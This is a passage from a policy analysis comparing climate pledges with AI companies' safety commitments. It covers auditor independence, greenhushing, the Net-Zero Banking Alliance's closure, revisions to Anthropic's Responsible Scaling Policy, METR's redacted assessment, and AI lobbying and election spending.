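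Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a commercial argument for rules, which would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Suppose a company asks two audit firms for quotes. One wants three months, access to unreleased models and the right to examine past test results. The other offers to finish in two weeks by reading the company's policies and interviewing its staff. Either audit would satisfy the accord. If the company picks the second firm, the first has a reason to offer a less thorough audit next time.

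Both firms have an interest in the answer. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, and rules requiring accreditation would probably bring it business and shut out small research groups that may know the models better. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The proposals to disclose commercial relationships and have someone else review the auditor's work are easier to accept because they would also constrain the firms proposing them.

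An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Listed companies pay their financial auditors, and the United States tightened the rules for those audits in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Auditors may no longer sell their clients certain consulting services, an independent committee of the board must hire the auditor, and a new oversight board inspects audit firms. The accord includes an auditor and a board committee but none of the rules that protect the auditor's independence. The signatories could adopt two of these rules without a new law, by having the board committee choose the auditor and by refusing to buy other services from the same firm.

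AI companies could go further by paying for audits through a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors. This would be closer to the Paris Agreement, where the secretariat picks the review team. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would instead create oversight outside both the AI companies and any industry-run body, and with it a market for independent verification.

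#### What the auditor measures

An independent auditor still needs a standard to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors design their studies inconsistently because they lack technical standards. Its members are the companies being assessed, so it may suit them to call the field immature. But evaluators also disagree about methods, and six companies looking for auditors before the same deadline will have few to choose from.

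Some standards are emerging. Desai describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2, an established report on a company's security and other controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. Frequent retesting suits products that change quickly, but a certificate for customers who deploy agents wouldn't necessarily show whether a developer's controls against biological weapons work, which the accord's auditors also have to assess.

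*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels would help readers even if no company reached the top one, because "audited at level 1" would be harder to mistake for a full examination than "audited" alone. The accord doesn't require any particular level.

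#### What the auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit by its deep and secure access to non-public information, and finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in older industries. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but would need the company's internal records to find out whether the company ignored an alarming result.

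AI companies now decide how much access to give outsiders. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models and so benefits from wider access, notes that several developers voluntarily let some outside organisations test models before release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether even Anthropic's approach to allowing such evaluations will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has to consider whether it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

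Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because someone could steal a model's weights from any outsider who has access to them. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, treats access and security as problems to manage together. For example, an auditor could work on the company's premises and use its machines, so that nothing sensitive left the building. Such arrangements take time and money, but they weaken the argument that security requires companies to keep auditors out.

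### Would strict criteria drive companies away?

A pledge with firm conditions may attract fewer signatories, and a company that stays out promises nothing. But a pledge that is easy to join may go unchecked. *The Click-and-Commit World Order* examines what Durkee calls pledging platforms, which invite anyone to promise something towards a shared goal. One of them, Net Zero Space, collects pledges to reduce debris in orbit, and participants can join by e-mail. Amazon's satellite project made a fairly specific promise there, to use altitudes and propulsion that let it bring old satellites down within a year, but the initiative doesn't monitor whether participants keep their promises.

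The largest example is the UN Global Compact, which asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Joining takes a few clicks, and the Compact claims more than 20,000 companies in over 160 countries. Durkee notes that the UN meanwhile dropped its efforts to write binding rules for corporations on the same subjects. Those efforts had already failed once before the Compact began, so the Compact may have filled a gap that would have existed anyway. Still, a long list of members can give the impression that somebody is dealing with a problem.

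Lax terms don't guarantee that companies will join a pledge or stay in it either. Many large banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance even though membership had made no measurable difference to their lending. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, which requires an outside auditor, but not the Paris Call, which mostly leaves outside evaluation to the developer's judgement. Who hosted the signing probably mattered more to them than how strict the text was. They may also have found the accord's auditing clause easy to accept because it didn't define "independent", so their signatures don't prove that they would accept a stricter clause.

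A pledge can avoid some of this conflict by admitting companies on easy terms and then publishing which criteria each one meets. The civil society coalition recommends something similar for corporate standards, because a pass or fail grade gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. A developer without an independent auditor could still sign, but its published entry would list no auditor, while its competitors' entries would name theirs.

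## Why do companies go quiet or withdraw their pledges?

Companies tend to retreat from a pledge when standing by it in public becomes riskier or more expensive than they expected. Banks with climate pledges faced new risks mostly from American politics and antitrust law, while AI companies mainly fear falling behind rivals. A retreat can take four forms, and only some of them show whether the company has changed what it does.

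| What the company does | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Says less about its goals or results | Fewer statements, with no clue whether the work goes on | A company sets a climate target and doesn't publicise it |
| Weakens a pledge openly | The old and new wording | HSBC moved its own net-zero date from 2030 to 2050 |
| Lets a pledge lapse without notice | Nothing, unless somebody kept the old pledge | Finnair's 2020 target vanished from its financial statements |
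| Leaves an alliance | One name fewer on a list | Large banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance |

A bank could leave an alliance and stop talking about the climate without changing its target or lending plans, and a bank that stays a member could miss every target without saying so.

### Greenhushing

Greenhushing means keeping quiet about environmental goals or results, whether or not the work goes on. Most figures on it come from surveys by South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy that also sells carbon credits. In 2022 it surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets, across 12 countries. Most had set science-based targets to help them reach net zero, but 23% did not plan to publicise these, according to The Japan Times (2022).

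For South Pole's January 2024 report, the research firm Sapio surveyed more than 1,400 companies, each with over 1,000 employees and a dedicated sustainability lead (South Pole, in Duurzaam Ondernemen, 2024). South Pole (2024) reports that in nine of the 14 sectors covered, most companies were deliberately cutting back their climate communications. Across the whole sample, 58% planned to say less about their net-zero progress and 44% found climate communication harder than a year earlier, according to the New Statesman.

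Greenhushing did not necessarily grow from 23% to 58% in two years, because the surveys measured different things. A company that cuts its climate press releases from 20 a year to 15 counts toward the 58%, even if it still publishes all its targets and emissions. NewClimate Institute adds that greenhushing has no agreed definition, that nobody independently checked the companies' answers, and that there is little empirical evidence of a trend. Net Zero Tracker's count of corporate targets has held steady, which also gives little sign that companies are hiding them.

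Some silence is an improvement, because an airline that deletes a slogan about greener flying after the Dutch ruling against KLM's vague advertising misleads fewer people. The public loses more when a company stops publishing the figures that would let others check its progress. South Pole's headline numbers don't separate these two kinds of silence.

### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance launched in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative and grew to nearly 150 banks, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to reach net zero and also had to align their financing with limiting warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

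Members began to leave in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the departures started in the United States and then spread to Canada. A similar group for investment firms, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025.

The alliance responded by giving its members more flexibility in its April 2025 guidance, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). But on 27 August its steering group opened a vote on ending membership and keeping only the guidance. In a statement published by UNEP FI (2025), the group called this the most appropriate model for continuing to support banks. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

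Banks can still use the guidance, but they no longer have a joint promise to keep or a deadline for setting interim targets.

#### Why the banks left

According to Insurance Journal (2025), some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. If banks with 40% of the world's banking assets jointly refused to lend to coal companies, those companies could struggle to borrow elsewhere. Singapore Law Watch attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits.

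The banks had not behaved much like a cartel. Sastry and colleagues found that members cut their lending to polluting sectors no more than other banks did. But a lawsuit costs money even if the bank wins, and a bank that gained little from membership could avoid the risk by leaving.

The cost of the targets probably explains less of the exodus than political and legal pressure does. The pledge had cost members little so far, and if strict rules had been the main problem, loosening them should have kept more banks in. But the 2030 targets were getting closer, and a bank that expected to miss them could leave and let others blame politics. Political and legal pressure still fits the timing and geography best, because the exodus began within two months of an election, in the country where lawmakers were making the allegations.

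Banks' own targets have since diverged. DBS, OCBC and UOB, the three Singaporean members, continued with their net-zero plans after the closure. Wells Fargo dropped some of its targets, and HSBC and UBS postponed some of theirs. Six banks are too few to represent nearly 150, but they show why membership is a poor guide to what a bank will do.

AI companies could face the same legal problem. If six competitors agreed to delay their most capable models, customers or politicians might call it a restriction of supply. A joint promise to hire auditors is much less open to that charge, but it also does less to slow a race between the companies.

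### How Anthropic's framework changed

An AI company can weaken its frontier safety framework by revising the text, without withdrawing from any agreement. The Future of Life Institute lists four companies as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Of these, Anthropic's changes are the easiest to trace because it keeps old versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* online and explains each change. The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4 of the policy. The trust in the fifth row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps the board oversee the company.

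| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or more open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three, with no tests fixed in advance | A new threshold for models that can speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for models that can help state weapons programmes |
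| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | — |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | — | The trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Only 200 or more employees must get the fully unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

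Some of the loosening is easy to defend. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

The timing of the May 2025 change makes it harder to accept. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers in the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be correct, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules and argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when an event that would trigger the rule is approaching.

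### Did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone?

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training for the situation that matters most, a close race. Its original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that version 3.0 of the policy removes this commitment.

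The promise had never been absolute. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the company's obligations depend on its competitors if Anthropic builds a model that could double the pace of AI progress and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe.

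| Competitors' position | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clearly none will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument or loses its lead |
| All that have one, or soon will, clearly have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| One of them lacks strong safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

Anthropic still promises to pause alone when it is far ahead and pausing would set it back least. In a close race, one careless competitor is enough to free it from having to pause. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Later versions of its framework state that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, but that leaves the decision to the company. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, contain no exception for careless rivals, so its framework now commits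 it to less than it promised in Seoul.

The change affects future safeguards more than present ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection. But Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, without committing to provide it alone.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A pause on such evidence would have persuaded few others to follow. The company also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and points out that a single company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's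 chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they think the promise to pause was still useful, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They also worry that other companies will copy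 the retreat without the risk reports that came with it.

The public-goods game supports Anthropic's argument about competition, since a reputational penalty that was large enough for countries became too small once rivals could profit from a player's caution. But conditional pledges need more disclosure than unconditional ones. Suppose two companies each promise to delay if they have strong evidence that the other is being careful. If neither publishes enough to provide that evidence, neither has to delay, even if both are careful and would have preferred to slow down.

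### The evidence METR couldn't publish

The more intensely companies compete, the harder it is for them to disclose information. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

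A UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The public had already received a simplified picture in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

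Anthropic doesn't redact everything it can. It had the right to veto or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the same report, but it removed nothing. That review relied only on the internal risk report. The November assessment drew on much more private data, so it was more likely to contain trade secrets.

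METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. As with the "C" that a country enters for a confidential figure, readers know that something is missing, which they usually don't when a company greenhushes. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement.

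### Can holding companies to their words backfire?

A company may go quiet if it risks more by speaking than by staying silent. Suppose publicity about a climate target is worth €2 million to a company but brings a 5% risk of a greenwashing case that would cost €30 million. The expected cost is €1.5 million, so the company speaks. If the risk rises to 10%, the expected cost is €3 million and silence becomes the better choice, although neither the target nor the company's emissions have changed. A €2 million penalty for failing to report would make speaking the better choice again, because it would cost a net €1 million and silence would cost €2 million.

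The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is weak evidence of this effect, because US lawmakers objected to banks making the pledge and would have had little objection to banks breaking it.

AI companies may soon provide a better test of whether legal risk weakens pledges. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing. But if regulators start comparing safety promises with conduct, a company that wrote "we will" will have more to defend than one that wrote "we may", which gives companies a reason to choose the weaker wording. Anthropic did not list legal risk among its reasons for version 3.0.

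Criticism alone has not silenced Anthropic so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A company that published no risk reports would have avoided that criticism. Anthropic still published another report in August and gave METR far more access in the autumn, though it then redacted much of what METR had learned.

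Criticism is less likely to backfire if critics treat an open, reasoned revision more leniently than a silent one. Anthropic's revisions partly qualify, since it publishes them and usually explains them, but its board approves them after consulting the trust, and no outside evaluator has to agree. A waiting period that kept looser rules from applying to models already in testing would also help. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but the model it was about to release would have had to meet the old standard.

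## Do companies lobby against what they pledge?

Many companies lobby against their climate pledges. Figures from InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, imply that about two-thirds of large companies with net-zero targets gave too little support to climate policy in 2023, either directly or through their trade associations. AI companies have a more mixed record. Some have opposed safety laws, others have supported them, and at least one has done both.

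### How InfluenceMap scores a company

InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* uses seven kinds of public evidence: company websites, social media and other publicity, answers to the disclosure platform CDP, submissions to governments, statements by chief executives, financial filings and reliable news reports. Analysts score each item from −2 (opposes a climate policy) to +2 (strongly supports it). If a government has proposed a specific measure to deliver its NDC, they compare the company's position with the original proposal, before industry had much chance to change it. Otherwise they compare it with the IPCC's findings on how to limit warming to 1.5°C.

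InfluenceMap gives detailed positions more weight than general statements. Suppose a steelmaker's website strongly supports a carbon price (+2), but its reply to a government consultation asks for exemptions that would weaken the proposal (−1). The plain average is +0.5. If the reply counts three times as much as the website, a weight invented for this example, the average falls to −0.25. On a scale from 0 to 100, the steelmaker's score drops from 63 to 44. InfluenceMap treats a score below 50 as a sign of conflict with the Paris Agreement's goals and one above 75 as broad support.

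InfluenceMap scores trade associations in the same way, then rates each company's link to them from 1 to 10. A seat on the board strengthens the link, while a large membership or a clear public disagreement with the association weakens it. InfluenceMap then combines the company's own score with its associations' scores to give a grade from A+ to F.

One weakness of InfluenceMap's method is that if analysts find no evidence in one category, they spread its weight over the others, so a company isn't penalized for staying silent in public and lobbying only in private meetings. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't see such meetings or show how much one company or association influenced a particular decision.

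InfluenceMap also calls its method policy-neutral, which is only partly true. A company can lose points for opposing a badly designed carbon tax even if it would support a better one. The IPCC describes many ways to limit warming to 1.5°C but doesn't prescribe laws, so someone has to decide which lobbying positions are consistent with those pathways.

The scoring is meant to give the same results whoever does it. That goal is ambitious, because the two researchers who scored the White House commitments agreed on only 76% of yes-or-no questions.

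### Companies with net-zero targets

InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) applied these grades to almost 300 of the world's largest companies. It found that 58% of them had a net-zero or similar target but gave too little support to climate policy. Among the 87% of companies that had a target, the share was about 67%.

"Greenwash" is a harsh word for some of these companies, because most of the 58% had middling grades, meaning that they supported some climate policies and resisted others. The more serious cases, with grades of D or below, made up 21.5% of all the companies, or about a quarter of those with targets. They included Chevron, ExxonMobil, Delta Air Lines and Stellantis.

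How much a company talked about net zero was almost unrelated to how it lobbied. The correlation between a company's lobbying grade and the number of its web pages that mentioned net zero was 0.11, so one explained about 1% of the variation in the other.

The trend in Europe is better. InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) covers nearly 200 companies, with and without net-zero targets. Between 2019 and 2025, the share whose lobbying fully matched climate science rose from 3% to 23%, and the share whose lobbying conflicted with it fell from 34% to 13%. The fully aligned share of trade associations rose more slowly, from 2% to 12%. InfluenceMap suspects a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which the few members with the most to lose push hardest and set the association's position. A company can therefore improve its own lobbying while its membership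 fees still fund lobbying that conflicts with climate science.

### What climate lobbying costs and buys

*Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a working paper by Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), estimated that companies spend an average of $295,921 a year lobbying against climate policy and $164,991 lobbying for it. The largest opponents had more carbon-intensive businesses. The paper also found that companies had recently begun to camouflage their climate lobbying, which HKU Business School's summary of the paper contrasts with their public messages about net zero.

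Spending on climate lobbying rises when legislation is under consideration. According to the University of Zurich's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, it grew from almost nothing in 2001 to $178 million in 2009, when Congress was considering the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have set a national limit on emissions. The bill passed the House and died in the Senate. In a peer-reviewed study in *Nature Climate Change*, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated that lobbying by both sides combined had reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The estimate relies on share prices to infer which companies expected to gain or lose, but it suggests that opponents' lobbying had more effect per dollar than supporters' did.

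### ExxonMobil and the methane charge

In January 2022 ExxonMobil pledged to reach net zero by 2050 for scope 1 and 2 emissions at the sites it operates. The pledge covers methane that leaks from its wells but not emissions from the fuel its customers burn. That August, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which charged oil and gas companies for methane emissions above a set limit, starting at $900 a tonne. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that includes ExxonMobil, opposed the charge and later campaigned for its repeal. In early 2025 Congress cancelled the rule for collecting it, before the first payments were due, and that summer it postponed the charge until 2034.

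The charge would have penalised emissions that ExxonMobil had promised to eliminate, so the association was working against what the company had pledged, though it is less clear that ExxonMobil itself was. The company had supported direct federal regulation of methane, and it could want to cut leaks but oppose a charge as the method. It is also unclear whether the association's campaign decided the outcome, because control of Congress and the presidency had changed hands in the meantime. But a company that disagrees with its association can say so publicly, press it to change, or leave.

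### Have lobbying reviews helped?

Investors have asked companies to review their lobbying more systematically. In March 2022, a group led by the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying. Under its 14 indicators, a company should compare its own lobbying and that of its trade associations with the 1.5°C goal, publish any conflicts and act on them.

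By mid-2025 more than 100 companies had published nearly 250 such reviews, according to InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025), and their quality had improved steadily. Unilever, Enel, IKEA and EDF met most of what investors asked for. But in a wider group of 450 companies active on climate policy, only 15% disclosed their direct lobbying completely and accurately, and almost 90% disclosed little or nothing useful about their associations.

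The reviews have therefore improved disclosure at some companies, mostly those under pressure from large investors. It is much less certain that they changed any lobbying. A company can publish an accurate review, admit that its association opposes climate policy and keep paying the association's fees. European companies' lobbying did improve, but the comparison starts in 2019, three years before the Global Standard. Many of these companies had also since invested in clean energy and stood to gain from climate laws. InfluenceMap checks these reviews for investors, so it isn't a disinterested judge of their value.

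### When does opposing a law contradict an AI pledge?

None of the three AI pledges on severe risk mentions lobbying, so a signatory can oppose any law without breaking its promise. Its lobbying can still be inconsistent with its pledge, but opposing a single bill is weak evidence of that, because the company might prefer a national law or object to a clause unrelated to the pledge.

A company would clearly contradict its pledge if it opposed a legal duty to do what it had promised and offered no comparable binding rule instead. For example, a company that signed the Seoul commitments could oppose a bill because the fines are too high without contradicting its promise to publish a safety framework. But if it asks legislators to delete the duty to publish a framework and proposes nothing in its place, it is trying to keep the freedom to break its promise.

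This test also avoids a problem with applying InfluenceMap's method to AI, which has no equivalent of the IPCC to provide a benchmark. The test can use a company's own pledge instead, although a company with a weak pledge would pass easily.

The table sets out some of the signatories' best-documented positions on five measures.

| Measure | In favour | Against, or seeking changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, on preventing catastrophic harm (vetoed in September 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, who founded xAI | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
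| California's SB 53, on publishing safety frameworks (signed in September 2025) | Anthropic | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, on safety plans and incident reports (signed in December 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, while also calling for a federal law | — |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025; xAI signed only its safety chapter | Meta refused to sign; Mistral's chief executive joined a call to delay the Act by two years |
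| Federal law overriding state AI laws (pre-emption) | OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March 2025 | Anthropic opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws |

Anthropic has the most consistent record of supporting regulation. That support fits its argument against pausing alone while its rivals go ahead, because a law would bind the rivals too. But Anthropic didn't support every draft, and it asked for changes to SB 1047 before telling Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

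OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In August 2024, three months after signing the Seoul commitments, it opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that the federal government should handle such risks. That is a respectable reason and doesn't contradict the commitments. But the following March, it proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. This comes closer to failing the test, because such a partnership isn't a comparable binding rule. OpenAI's later support for New York's law counts in its favour.

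Mistral signed the EU's code in the same month that its chief executive asked for a delay to the law behind it, which shows how little a single position can reveal about a company.

OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying for 2024 and Anthropic $720,000. These figures are of limited help in checking whether companies lobby against their pledges, because US filings name the bills a company lobbied on but don't have to state which side it took.

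### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Two networks dominated. The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker built on federal filings. The fundraising total for Public First's parent nonprofit is from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

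| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without federal ones |
| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the parent nonprofit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
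| Raised | $80.8 million | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on races | $37.3 million | At least $23.3 million |

Both networks include a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the list is incomplete. Meta had its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another tracker, lists two, one with $45 million and the other with $20 million, that had spent almost nothing when the tracker was compiled.

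The Brockmans donated their own money, not OpenAI's, and gave about 14 times what OpenAI disclosed for lobbying in 2024. Anthropic gave company money to a nonprofit, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending it on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because the group could use Anthropic's money for other costs and spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Critics also suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its business. Even if they are right, its lobbying would still be consistent with its pledges.

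The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him. So OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against an author of a law that OpenAI had welcomed. This is the most striking mismatch on the AI side, although the money was personal and a donor can oppose a candidate for reasons unrelated to the law.

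Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation. After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

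A network that backs likely winners can win most of its races without influencing many of them. Molly White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The threat of spending may still make legislators wary of proposing AI laws. But NOTUS reports that limits on state AI laws had already failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

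## How did voluntary climate disclosure become mandatory, and is AI following?

Climate disclosure began as a questionnaire that companies could ignore and took about twenty years to become a legal duty in the UK, the EU and California. Some governments have since cut back their requirements. In AI, a state law on safety frameworks came a little over two years after companies made their first joint pledge, but it leaves the content of the frameworks almost entirely to the companies.

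### From questionnaires to law

In 2002 the Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, wrote on behalf of 35 investors to ask the world's largest companies about their emissions. The investors wanted to know which of their holdings would lose value if governments made emitting carbon expensive, and sharing one questionnaire was cheaper than each investor asking separately. More than 23,000 companies answered CDP in 2023.

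Financial regulators drove the next step because they feared that investors who knew little about climate risks might one day sell the same assets all at once. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended that companies make 11 disclosures, such as who on the board oversees climate risk and how the business would cope with different amounts of warming. Companies could choose which ones to make. According to the task force's last status report, published in 2023, 58% of the public companies it reviewed made at least five of the 11, and only 4% made all of them.

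By then companies faced several competing sets of voluntary standards, and many wanted just one. In 2021 the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most countries set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The board absorbed some of the competing bodies and in June 2023 published a climate standard built on the TCFD's recommendations. The standard is binding only where a government adopts it, as Australia did for its largest companies from 2025.

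Other governments had already made disclosure mandatory. From 2013, the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, and in April 2022 it turned the TCFD's recommendations into a legal duty for its largest companies. The EU had required sustainability reports from large companies since the 2010s, but investors found them hard to compare. In 2022 the EU adopted the much broader Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which would have covered about 50,000 companies.

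In 2023 California passed two climate disclosure laws, the first of their kind in a US state, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarizes them. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions every year. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. Apple supported SB 253. A company that already measures its emissions has little to lose from such a law, which requires its competitors to do the same.

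### The retreat

The table shows where the main rules stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UK duty based on the TCFD | In force since 2022 |
| EU reporting directive | In force, but for far fewer companies |
| US securities rule | Never took effect; its regulator has proposed to rescind it |
| California SB 253, scopes 1 and 2 | In force; first reports due on 10 November 2026 |
| California SB 253, scope 3 | Blocked by a federal appeals court |
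| California SB 261 | Blocked by the same court |

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved its climate disclosure rule in March 2024. The rule required large listed companies to disclose their scope 1 and 2 emissions if these mattered to investors, and left out scope 3. Opponents sued, the SEC suspended the rule, and after the change of president it stopped defending the rule in court. In June 2026 the SEC formally proposed rescinding the rule, according to 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*. Rescission would save public companies more than $7.9 billion, according to an estimate cited in West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that the SEC may have to return to court because investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal.

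The EU narrowed its disclosure law before most of the 50,000 companies it covered had filed a report. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of these companies to reduce paperwork and help European firms compete. The final version exempts even more, covering only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

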